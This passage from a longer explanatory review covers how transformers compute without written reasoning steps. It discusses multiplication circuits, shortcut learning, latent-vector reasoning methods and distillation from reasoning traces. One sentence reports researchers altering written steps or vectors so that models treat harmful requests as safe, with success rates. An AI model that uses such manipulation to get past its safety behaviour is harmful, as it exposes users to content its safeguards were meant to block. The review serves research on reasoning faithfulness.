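To follow the calculation, call the digits of the first number a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃, starting from the units, and those of the second b₀ to b₃. The partial sum for position k adds every product of two digits whose positions total k:

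sₖ = sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all i + j = k

Adding the carry from the previous position gives the running sum, ĉₖ. Its last digit is the answer digit, cₖ, and the rest is the next carry, rₖ:

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

rₖ = ĉₖ / 10, rounded down

For 3746 × 2958, which is 11,080,668, the first three digits from the right work out as follows:

| Position | Partial sum | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit | Carry out |
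|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6×8 = 48 | 0 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 4×8 + 6×5 = 62 | 4 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7×8 + 4×5 + 6×9 = 130 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 13 |

The third digit therefore depends on six digits of the question, three from each number. Digits in the middle of the answer depend on more, and their carries are larger.

### Storing pairs and fetching them

The network reads this problem as "6 4 7 3 * 8 5 9 2". It then reads some marker symbols and writes the answer digits, again starting with the units. Bai and colleagues averaged its attention patterns over 1,000 problems to see which tokens each head reads. In the first layer, most heads read just two digits at a time, one from each number, and store the pair at the current token. These are the pairs behind the third answer digit:

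| Token where the first layer stores the pair | Digits it reads | Use in the third digit |
|---|---|---|
| 8, the units of 2958 | 7 and 8 | partial sum (56) |
| 9, the hundreds of 2958 | 4 and 5 | partial sum (20) |
| 9, the hundreds of 2958 | 6 and 9 | partial sum (54) |
| 8, the first answer digit | 4 and 8 | carry (32) |
| 8, the first answer digit | 6 and 5 | carry (30) |

Just before the network writes the third answer digit, two heads in the second layer read the tokens that hold these pairs. The network stores some of the pairs long before it uses the result. For instance, it stores 7 and 8 before it has read the rest of the second number. The remaining product, 6 × 8, affects the third digit only through two carries, and the researchers were not certain where the network gets it.

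Strictly speaking, the first layer stores the two digits and not yet their product. A head that gives a share α of its attention to one digit and the rest to the other outputs

α × A + (1 − α) × B

where A and B are sets of numbers that represent the two digits. In a plot, the outputs for all pairs form clusters, one for each value of the first digit. Inside each cluster, the second digit produces a smaller copy of the same arrangement. This preserves which two digits the head read, so a later part of the network can work out their product. Bai and colleagues describe their analysis as partial, and it doesn't trace how the pairs become a sum.

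They also trained probes to read the running sum from the second layer, just after its attention heads. For the third to seventh answer digits, the probes were far more accurate on the network trained with steps than on the ordinary one.

The two networks also represented the digits differently. In the successful network's last layer, the ten digits sat at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Each digit sat opposite the one that differs from it by 5. The ordinary network's digits had no obvious pattern.

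The prism comes from repeating waves, much like the circles that Goodfire found in Llama. Six components (a constant and waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 digits) accounted for a median of 99% of the variation in the last layer. Six components would account for about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers on average, so the 99% reflects a real pattern. The figure for the network's input representations of the digits was a less striking 84%.

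### Teaching the running sum directly

The ordinary network learned the first, second and last answer digits quickly and the third later, but it never learned the four in between. About 81% of its digits were right, although almost none of its complete answers were. Bai and colleagues concluded that it had settled into a solution that missed the connections between distant digits. When they changed one digit of a question at a time, its predictions for the middle of the answer didn't respond to some of the earlier digits that should have affected them, whereas the predictions of the network trained with steps did.

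If the missing connections were the problem, training the network to track the running sum should help even without written steps. The researchers attached a small linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained the readouts to predict the running sum at every answer digit. With z for a readout's prediction, the total loss was

loss = answer loss + λ × average of (z − ĉₖ)²

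where λ sets the weight of the extra term. The same two-layer design then reached 99% accuracy, with no chain of thought at any point in training. The running sums were still a scaffold, but they never appeared in the text.

This network also stored pairs of digits in its first layer, but one of its second-layer heads read all the relevant digits at once, which the researchers hadn't seen in the first network. So the two networks, trained with different support, learned to multiply in similar but not identical ways.

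Other changes to training can also help. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer network on the answers to a million four-digit multiplications. It got 1% right when the digits ran together and up to 89% when spaces separated them. The researchers think each space gives the network a free position to prepare the next digit. Size can help too. MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model, reached 95% on four-digit numbers without written steps. Ordinary training therefore doesn't always fail, although written steps made success possible in a very small network.

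Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that the long-range connections come from writing the digits in a line and giving them to a transformer. When the digit products are laid out on a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells. A tiny network that repeatedly applies one local rule, trained on numbers of up to 6 binary digits, multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without error. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from the transformer and the layout than from multiplication, though it doesn't contradict the account of what the two-layer transformer learned.

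### A hidden route that differs from the written one

The written steps in these experiments multiply the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time. For 3746 × 2958, they would give 29,968, then 187,300 and a total of 217,268, and so on. They would not include 130 or 136, the partial sum and running sum for the third digit. The probe therefore recovered a quantity absent from the written steps, and the attention heads gathered digit pairs by answer position, not by row. Bai and colleagues report no test for the row totals, so the network might compute those as well, but their account does not require this.

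The steps seem to have helped the network find a correct method, though not necessarily the one they described. For multiplication this makes no practical difference, because both methods give the same product. It would matter to a developer who wanted a model to decide for particular reasons, as the refund shop might.

Two proofs show how different the hidden computation can be, even on the same task. The task is to look at a row of bits and say whether an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are on. Learning this from answers alone is extremely hard. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train on written steps that combine the secret bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one result is left. They delete one round of steps at a time and prove that a simplified transformer learns to do each round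 in a separate layer. In an experiment with 16 secret bits among 30, the transformer reached 100% accuracy after four stages, and the loss jumped at each deletion and then recovered.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a single-layer network can also learn this task when its written steps are removed one at a time. The network adds up all the secret bits at once and checks whether the total is odd. Both groups built part of the solution into the network. Huang and colleagues fixed in advance which layer handles which round, and Tsilivis and colleagues supplied the odd-or-even check. The proofs therefore show that both methods can be learned under these conditions, but not which one an ordinary transformer would learn.

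In the clock-face experiments, wider networks absorbed the steps more often than deeper ones with the same number of weights, and even some single-layer networks succeeded. This suggests that the networks did much of the work in parallel, since a network that did one written step per layer would need more depth.

### Which evidence is causal

The attention patterns show which tokens a head reads, and the probe shows that the second layer contains the running sum. Neither proves that the network uses this information to choose a digit. Changing the digits of the question tests whether they affect the answer, but not which internal steps produce the effect. The experiment with the extra loss changes the training, so it is good evidence that learning to track the running sum helps a network learn to multiply. It doesn't show that the finished network relies on that sum. Bai and colleagues report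 no activation patching, which could have tested this directly.

Satariyan and colleagues did use patching on their network, which had never been trained with written steps. At the space before each answer digit, the network's activations formed a ring, and position around the ring corresponded to the carry. The researchers paired problems with the same or nearly the same partial sum but different carries, then copied the activations at that space from one problem into the other.

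A partial sum of 130 plus a carry of 10 is 140, which gives the digit 0. With a carry of 5, the total is 135 and the digit is 5. If the network uses the copied activations, its answer should change from 0 to 5. For one middle digit, the answer changed as predicted in up to 84% of cases, even though the network's last layer still had access to the rest of the problem.

The same change had only a partial effect on the next few digits, apparently because the network first assembles the carry at a neighboring position and moves it later. The test also can't separate the carry from the running sum, because changing one changes the other when the partial sum is held constant. The result is still direct evidence that a transformer can use a hidden quantity of this kind to multiply, though this was a different network from the one that learned from written steps.

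### Tasks that need more steps than layers

The evidence for hidden computation comes mostly from small networks and from tasks with exact rules. The best-understood network has two layers and multiplies only four-digit numbers. It got a perfect score on problems of the same length as those in training, which is weak evidence that it could solve longer ones. GSM8K is closer to ordinary reasoning, but no one has explained in comparable detail how Mistral 7B reached 51% on it.

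Absorbing the steps can also make a method less reliable. When Tsilivis and colleagues tested their clock-face networks on lists with unusually large numbers, accuracy tended to fall as the networks wrote fewer steps. Networks that wrote every step hardly got worse. The mixture-trained networks were more accurate on these lists when they wrote their steps than when they answered directly.

Some tasks can't move into the layers once they are long enough. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that without the content of its written steps, any transformer, however it was trained, can do no better than a circuit of fixed depth. Such a circuit can handle multiplication, because it can calculate all the digit products at once and add them in parallel. Tracking five objects through a long series of shuffles is much harder, because each result depends on the one before.

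In experiments on tasks of this type, small transformers that wrote down each intermediate result solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128 moves. Transformers trained without the steps failed on long sequences, and adding layers only raised the length at which they failed. When the researchers erased the steps from a model that had been writing them correctly, its accuracy fell to chance. A model can therefore learn exactly the method its written steps describe and still be unable to carry it out without writing the steps down.

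## When is hidden reasoning only a shortcut?

Deng and colleagues' multiplication network probably learned a correct method, because a wrong one would soon fail on random digits. On other tasks, a model can answer many questions correctly without writing any steps and still fail when the order of the facts or the position of a minus sign changes.

### Two networks trained on the same arithmetic

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?". They never showed the network written steps, so the experiment is about which kind of hidden reasoning a network learns, not about the effect of removing support. The training problems had one to five steps, and results wrapped around after 22 so that every answer was a single token.

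When each problem's lines always came in the order needed to solve it, the network solved every test problem of the lengths it had trained on. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, both longer than any it had trained on.

Activation patching gave a fairly clear picture of the network's method. When the researchers changed one number, the activations that affected the answer were at the end of each line, in later layers for later lines. When they changed the numbers in the first two lines but kept the second line's result the same, the copied activations had little effect from the third line on. The network was apparently passing on the result and not the numbers used to compute it. The network failed completely when the researchers let tokens attend only to the current line, but accuracy recovered quickly once tokens could also attend to the previous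 line.

The researchers then trained a network on the same kind of problems with the lines shuffled. It solved only about 40% of five-step problems, and the order of the lines in the test made little difference. Most of its errors came on problems where a variable followed a minus sign. A small change to the problem above illustrates why:

| Method | If b = a − 3 | If b = 10 − a |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | a = 8, b = 5, c = 9 | a = 8, b = 2, c = 6 |
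| Adding up the numbers with their signs | 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9 | 6 + 2 + 10 + 4 = 22 |

Adding up the numbers in any order works in the first case but fails in the second, because the minus sign applies to everything that went into a. On five-step problems with the lines in order, the network's accuracy was 92% when no variable followed a minus sign, 20% when one did, and 3% to 5% when two or more did. A random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

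Patching a larger version of the network on three-step problems supports this explanation. Only the positions of the numbers and the final output affected the answer, unless a variable followed a minus sign, in which case that variable's position mattered too.

In the refund example, counting days gave the right answer to every training case, but adding up the numbers would get many of the arithmetic problems wrong even in training. A quarter of the lines after the first subtracted a variable, so about 68% of five-step problems had at least one such line, and adding would give the wrong answer to most of those. The network may have memorized some of them, since the researchers saw rapid overfitting when they included every possible order.

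The successful network did the arithmetic step by step, but it would presumably fail if someone shuffled the lines. In its training data, each line used the result of the line before, so it never had to locate the line that defined a variable. Lin and colleagues think this fixed order is why it succeeded.

The researchers also tested four large models from 2024, telling them to answer without writing steps. GPT-4o solved nearly all three-step problems with no subtracted variables but only about 30% of those with two. It did better than that on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables, so the number of steps doesn't explain the drop. The evidence that these models use the same shortcut is weaker, because the researchers didn't examine their internal computations and subtracting a variable may simply be harder for them.

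### Step-by-step reasoning that breaks easily

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, compared a model trained with written steps to one that was only told not to write any. The first was a Mistral 7B trained with Stepwise Internalization on grade-school word problems, and the second was Qwen2.5 72B, a general-purpose chat model. Both solved chains of additions and subtractions, while Yu used probes to try to read each intermediate result from the activations at the last token of the question.

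In Mistral, the results became readable in successively later layers. The more steps a problem had, the later each result appeared. The second result's readability began to rise sharply at layer 20 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the model reached the end of its 32 layers before it could work out the last two results.

In Qwen, the probes could recover the starting value and the final answer but almost none of the intermediate results. Yu suspects that Qwen was relying on experience to guess the answer. The probes alone don't establish this, because they covered only the last token. The successful network in the earlier experiment kept its intermediate results at the ends of the lines, and Qwen may have done the same.

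Yu then changed the presentation of the problems without making them harder for a person:

| Model and number of steps | Original | Equations in reverse order | All values divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 3 steps | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral, 4 steps | 31.9% | 4.7% | 15.2% |
| Qwen, 3 steps | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen, 4 steps | 83.2% | 41.9% | 80.5% |

Qwen models that wrote out their steps scored nearly 100% on every version of the problem. Mistral, the model with the clearest evidence of step-by-step calculation, lost the most accuracy. When the equations came in reverse order, the probes could read only the starting value from Mistral. This shows that a model can calculate intermediate results internally and still depend on the format of the problem. Qwen is about ten times larger than Mistral, so the comparison doesn't establish that training with written steps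 made Mistral more fragile.

### Vectors in place of written steps

A model that answers immediately has only one pass through its layers to finish the calculation. Two methods, Coconut and CODI, give it more passes without having it write words. Normally, a model converts its last layer's activations into a token and reads that token back in. Coconut feeds the activations, a list of numbers called a vector, directly back as the next input. Its training begins with written steps and replaces them with vectors in stages, starting from the first step. CODI instead trains the model to give the right answer using vectors while matching, at certain points, the activations of a teacher that writes out its steps.

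Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, repeated the original Coconut experiments with GPT-2. On ProsQA, a logic test that requires planning, the model scored 96.3% with vectors and 77.7% with written steps. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 34.2% with vectors and 42.0% with written steps.

They then tested whether larger models use what is in the vectors. They trained four open models on logic puzzles and had them answer multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU, using either five vectors or written steps. Then they swapped in the vectors or steps from a different question:

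| Model | Written steps: own, then swapped | Vectors: own, then swapped | Answers that changed (steps, vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 52.8%, 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 73.1%, 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 62.3%, 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 74.9%, 23.1% |

Steps from the wrong question greatly reduced accuracy, while vectors from the wrong question barely affected it. In another test, the researchers altered activations to make the model treat harmful requests as safe. In Llama 3, altering the written steps worked 50% of the time, compared with 5% for the vectors. In Qwen, the rates were 12% and 10%.

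Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are mostly placeholders. But these models had learned to use vectors on logic puzzles, and many exam questions require recalling a fact rather than working through steps, so the vectors may well have contributed little. Swapping in written steps from another question is also more disruptive than swapping vectors, because written steps can state a wrong answer outright.

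The researchers also planted misleading cues in Coconut's training data. In one experiment with Llama 3 8B, option C was correct for about 75% of the training questions. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original questions.

The other experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions usually require combining several facts. To each training question, the researchers added a passage that contained plenty of information related to the right answer but never stated it. The trained model scored almost 100% when test questions had similar passages, 13% when they had none, and nearly 0% when the passages pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored just over 60% in all three cases.

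Training with vectors doesn't protect a model from shortcuts in its data. It's less clear whether it makes shortcuts more likely, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on the same data with written steps throughout. After the first pass through the data, which used only written steps, the model gave the suggested wrong answer in about 20% of the relevant cases. This rose to nearly 100% after the second pass, which introduced the vectors but also gave the model more practice with the cue.

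Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found evidence that vectors can affect a model's answers. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of three models on grade-school mathematics and tested them on similar problems. Each version used six vectors. When they set one vector to zero, several versions changed 10% to 20% of their answers, or more. For versions trained and tested on commonsense questions, the figure was mostly below 10%.

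They also stopped the models early. On commonsense questions, the models usually found most of the answers they would ever find within the first few vectors. On mathematics problems, several models kept solving more up to the sixth vector. The two tests suggest that the vectors contribute to the arithmetic. But an input of all zeros might disrupt a model simply because it is unusual, even if the vector it replaced held nothing useful. Swapping vectors between mathematics problems would be a better test.

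The vectors don't seem to reproduce the written chain of steps. Changing a written step mainly affected the next step, but the effect of changing a vector often skipped the next one, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early vector to the last. These models may be doing several parts of the calculation in parallel, or settling on an answer early and passing it forward. A further test on yes-or-no questions was inconclusive. The models' own output favored one answer from early on, but a probe still found considerable support for the other until the last vector.

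### Longer reasoning and harder problems

Reasoning about competition mathematics is long and varied, which makes it harder to internalize. Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Internalization Fails*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on traces from two stronger reasoning models and gradually shortened the traces during training, with little benefit. In another experiment, they cut off the student model's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens. The student then wrote more in the text after the reasoning, apparently moving some of the work there instead of doing it internally. Of the shorter training texts they tried, the best was the text the teacher writes after it finishes reasoning.

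The design in *Masked Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati) varies how much of the teacher's trace is withheld from a very small student, which gets 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of it. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same group, used on-policy distillation with two copies of the same model. The teacher gets the problem and the first part of a trace, while the student gets only the problem. To match the teacher, the student has to continue as though it had already worked through the hidden part.

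One of their tasks was to color the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a color. The training graphs had 10 points and 18 connections and needed three or four colors. The harder test graphs in the table had 30 connections and needed six. These are the results for Qwen3 4B:

| Model | Familiar graphs | Harder graphs | Average tokens on familiar graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, thinking off | 29.2% | 13.7% | 1,576 |
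| Before training, thinking on | 91.9% | 45.4% | 6,185 |
| After training, none of the trace hidden | 92.3% | 46.7% | 6,369 |
| After training, 30% hidden | 95.8% | 71.1% | 4,112 |
| After training, 70% hidden | 97.5% | 79.5% | 3,274 |
| After training, all hidden | 11.5% | 10.5% | 67 |

Hiding part of the trace clearly helped, even on harder graphs. Kalwar and colleagues take the student's shorter responses as evidence that it had internalized the hidden part, and they note that its traces seem to begin in the middle of an argument. But a student can also write less because it has learned a more direct style. This kind of training can shorten responses even when nothing is hidden. On grade-school mathematics, the average response fell from 2,332 tokens with thinking on to 1,061 after such training.

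The students trained with the whole trace hidden are a stricter test. On grade-school mathematics, the student scored 91.4%, up from 86.1% with thinking off before training, but it still wrote about 300 tokens per problem, enough for a worked solution. On graph coloring, it wrote little more than the list of colors, and its accuracy fell below its starting level. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 17.8%. Before training, it had scored 18.9% with thinking off and 61.1% with thinking on. These results give little sign that the full reasoning had moved into the model's layers.

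Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's final solutions had a more misleading result, because the student did well only on familiar graphs. It got 88.7% of those right in about 68 tokens, which made it seem to have absorbed the reasoning almost completely, but it got only 11.4% of the harder graphs in the table right. On grade-school mathematics, it got everything wrong and kept writing until it reached the length limit.

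This could be a shortcut that works only on graphs like those in training, or a sound method that needs more steps on harder graphs than the model's layers allow. The researchers didn't examine the activations, so their results don't show which it is. The amount of training may also have contributed. Fine-tuning ran for 30,000 batches of 16 examples, which is at least 48 passes through the training problems, while on-policy distillation ran for only 200 batches of 16 problems at a lower learning rate.

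### Conditions that favor computation

A regular order of steps is the condition with the best experimental support, because the two GPT-2 networks differed mainly in whether their training problems followed one. Shuffling the lines also adds routes from the question to the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether irregularity or the number of routes causes the difficulty. The failure on competition mathematics fits either explanation, but Heddaya and colleagues used long, diverse traces, and either property could be responsible.

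A model that does one step after another needs enough layers, as Mistral's five-step problems illustrate, but more layers don't guarantee a better method. When Lin and colleagues doubled GPT-2's layers from 12 to 24 and trained it from scratch on shuffled problems, accuracy didn't improve. A model also doesn't always need one layer per step. Tsilivis and colleagues cite a proof that, for tasks like their clock-face sums, the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Such parallel solutions are often called shortcuts too, although they can give the exact answer to every problem up to a given length.

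More data helps if it includes the cases that a shortcut gets wrong. After further training on shuffled problems, a pretrained 24-layer GPT-2 scored 5% on five-step problems where the lines were in order and every variable that could follow a minus sign did. Doubling the number of distinct training problems of each length raised this to 25%, and using ten times as many five-step problems raised it to 47%. This trend is more encouraging than Lin and colleagues' conclusion that more data doesn't fix the underlying flaw, particularly since only about 0.4% of the five-step training problems would have been of this kind. An obvious next experiment is to make such problems more common in the training data.

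A more controlled experiment shows how specific the missing cases can be. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on invented facts and on questions that combine two of them. For example, a question might combine "Ana's boss is Ben" and "Ben's town is Oslo" by asking for the town of Ana's boss. The networks first memorized their training data, then learned to answer new combinations of facts they had already seen in two-step questions. Much later, they could also answer questions whose first fact they had seen only on its own.

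By then, the network was using the intermediate result. When the researchers copied the activations for "Ben" into a different question, the network's answer often changed to the correct one for Ben. Reading the intermediate result from the activations would have been poor evidence of this, since the researchers could do so 92% of the time even while the network was only memorizing.

But the network never learned to use a fact in the second step unless it had trained on questions that used that fact there. The researchers confirmed this by removing some facts from the second step of all training questions. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts second, even if it had used them in the first step. Its other answers were unaffected. It may have to store a separate copy of each fact in its later layers, where the second lookup takes place. If so, a wider variety of first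 steps wouldn't help, because the network needs to practice using each fact in the same step where it will need it later.

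## Do students trained on reasoning traces learn the reasoning?

In chain-of-thought distillation, a student trains on a teacher's written steps as well as its answers, and it usually writes its own steps afterward. Suppose the refund shop had saved the chatbot's reasoning with every decision, such as "The order is 40 days old, so the supplier will no longer pay." A student trained on this text would give reasons too. But the remark about the supplier would appear with every order older than 30 days, so the student could learn to write it just by counting days. It would then write something false about a 45-day-old order whose claim was still open, and anyone who compared the trace with the order record would notice.

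Three claims about training on reasoning traces are worth separating. The first is that it produces a better student than training on the same answers alone. The second is that the content of the traces helps the student with unfamiliar problems, which researchers can test by damaging the traces. The third is that the student's own traces are valid, meaning that each step is true and follows from the problem. Researchers can test this only by checking the steps as well as the answers.

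### Why traces seemed likely to carry reasoning

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) expected that written explanations would contain knowledge that a small model would otherwise need many examples to discover. One of their examples asks how much more carpet someone needs to cover an 11-by-15-foot room if they already have 16 square feet. A large model explains that area is length times width and then calculates (11 × 15) − 16. A student model trained only on the answer, 149, has to work out the formula for itself.

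They trained students on two tasks, answering the question and writing the explanation, with a tag to say which was wanted:

total loss = answer loss + λ × explanation loss

Here λ sets how much the explanations count in training. On one benchmark, a student with 770 million parameters, trained on 80% of the available data, beat a 540-billion-parameter model. The student didn't have to write an explanation before answering, so the result shows that explanations are useful for training but not whether the student reasons in the way they describe.

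### What traces add to answers

In recent experiments, students still score higher when trained on traces. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) trained students on questions about mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. With adapter training, Qwen3.5 9B scored 86.2% after learning from full traces and 78.1% after learning from answers alone. When another model first shortened the traces to about 9% of their length, the score was 81.5%. However, a student trained on traces also writes steps during the test, which gives it more computation per question. The comparison doesn't separate this benefit from anything the student learned about the subject.

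Testing only on familiar questions can also hide what traces contribute. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and tested it on a similar set called 2Wiki:

| Training | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6% | 52.1% |
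| Edited and selected traces | 58.4% | 68.6% |

Training on unedited traces looks like a poor choice on MuSiQue, but on 2Wiki it did not make the student worse, while training on answers made it slightly worse. Training on edited traces worked best on both datasets, but it also put extra weight on the final answer, so the editing may not explain the whole advantage.

### Scrambled and ignored explanations

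Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested whether an explanation has to make sense. One of their questions asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could probably pitch a baseball faster, and the teacher explains that bodybuilders typically have more strength. The researchers put such explanations before or after the answer, sometimes with the words in random order. These are the average scores for three small models on three sets of commonsense questions:

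| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Explanation, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then explanation | 73.2% |
| Scrambled explanation, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then scrambled explanation | 72.0% |

A student that answers before it explains can't use the explanation to find the answer, so the gain must come from how training changed its weights. When the explanation came after the answer, its word order hardly mattered, and a few key words worked about as well as the whole explanation. For the baseball question, "strength" may be enough to link bodybuilders with fast pitches. These questions need very little reasoning, though, so the result may not extend to problems with many steps.

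A student that writes an explanation before its answer can still ignore the explanation. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly replaced half the tokens in students' explanations, and a student trained on human explanations scored only 1.1 percentage points lower on commonsense questions. To make students use their explanations, the researchers had the teacher argue for wrong answers, then trained the student to give the wrong answer when given such an argument, with a tag marking these examples. Because the same question appeared with different answers, the student had to use the explanation.

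After this training, the student's answers depended more on its explanations, and its accuracy was about the same. Larger students were more accurate but relied less on their explanations, probably because they could answer more of the questions without them.

### How much damage a trace can take

Longer mathematical traces survive some kinds of damage surprisingly well. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5 32B on about 4,600 traces and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests:

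| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |

The researchers conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. But the student may still need correct content and have recovered it from the noisy digits. When 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time: the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the rest. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so a student that learned these frequencies would still assign the right digit the highest probability. When every digit is random, the right one appears no more often than any other.

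A trace with a wrong final answer may also be only mildly damaged, since one slip can spoil the answer to an otherwise sound argument. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained several models only on traces that ended in wrong answers. These models improved 94.7% as much in mathematics as models trained on correct traces. Qwen3 4B improved from about 13% to 34.6% on its own training problems, although every trace it had seen for them ended in a wrong answer. The researchers think these models already have most of the knowledge they need and learn from traces how to organize it into long, step-by-step work.

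Students can copy the appearance of such work without getting better at solving problems. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps from the training traces, the student used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before training, but its accuracy didn't improve. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small students that repeat themselves and reconsider so much that they never reach an answer.

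### Traces with the wrong facts

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested traces in which every step was wrong. They wrote a program that produces two-step traces for questions about a passage. The first step names the type of question, and the second picks out the relevant fact. For example, one question asks where a man worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966, and the relevant fact is that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. Some students trained on correct traces, and others trained on traces with the wrong question type and the wrong fact. Every training example had the correct final answer.

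| Questions and student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Overlapping dates, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Overlapping dates, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web searches, Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Web searches, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Simple stories, Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
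| Simple stories, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Correct traces beat incorrect ones in only four of the seven comparisons, and answers alone beat correct traces in five. The researchers also report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. This appears to be a share of all test problems, including those where the student's trace was wrong, so it isn't the chance that a correct trace ended in the right answer.

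The students' own traces differed less than their training data did. After training on the wrong facts, Llama 3.2 1B still picked out the right fact for 74% of the date questions, compared with 79% after training on the right ones. This may partly explain why the incorrect traces did so little harm. A student can also often find the answer in the passage without any steps, so it has little need for the trace.

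*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a more extreme version, in which each training maze was paired with a trace from a different maze. The model found correct paths 98.0% of the time, compared with 100% after training on correct traces, although none of the traces it produced was valid. The gap was wider on another type of maze, at 76.6% against 99.3%. *Position* (2025), an opinion paper, suggests that a consistent pattern in the traces may matter more than their meaning.

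### When problems get longer

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swapping test on problems of controlled length. The students were small models trained from scratch, so they had not learned any mathematics beforehand. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and facts about each manatee's organs, then asks how many organs each marsh contains. The student has to ignore irrelevant facts and do the calculations in a workable order. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 23.

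| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| None, answers only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| From a different problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All sentences scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

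A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because all results wrap around after 22 and multiplication by zero is common. So students trained with swapped traces or no traces had learned almost nothing useful for the longer problems. This is the clearest evidence that the content of traces helps students generalize.

The 82% score with swapped traces is also less surprising given that the student with no traces did better. Most of those problems are short enough for a model to solve within its layers, without writing anything. This probably explains the weaker effect in the maze and passage experiments. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar mazes had a different layout but the same grid size, whereas their own harder problems need more sequential steps.

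The scrambled traces show that a trace can be useful without being valid. The student trained on traces with the first 10% of sentences scrambled wrote only traces that failed the checks, yet it performed as well as the student trained on correct traces. But scrambling the beginning may lose little, because a trace has to start with numbers that the problem states directly. The intact sentences that follow still let the student do most of the calculation in writing.

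### Right answers from invalid steps

Puduppully and colleagues also checked the traces that the student wrote after training only on correct traces. A program tested whether each step used the right quantities and did the arithmetic correctly.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

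At 23 operations, the program couldn't read 352 of the 750 invalid traces. Another 377 looked fine on their own but used the wrong quantity somewhere. In 234 of these, the mistake happened to produce the right value. In the manatee problem, for example, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so a student could add the wrong 21 and still get the right total. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero erased the error.

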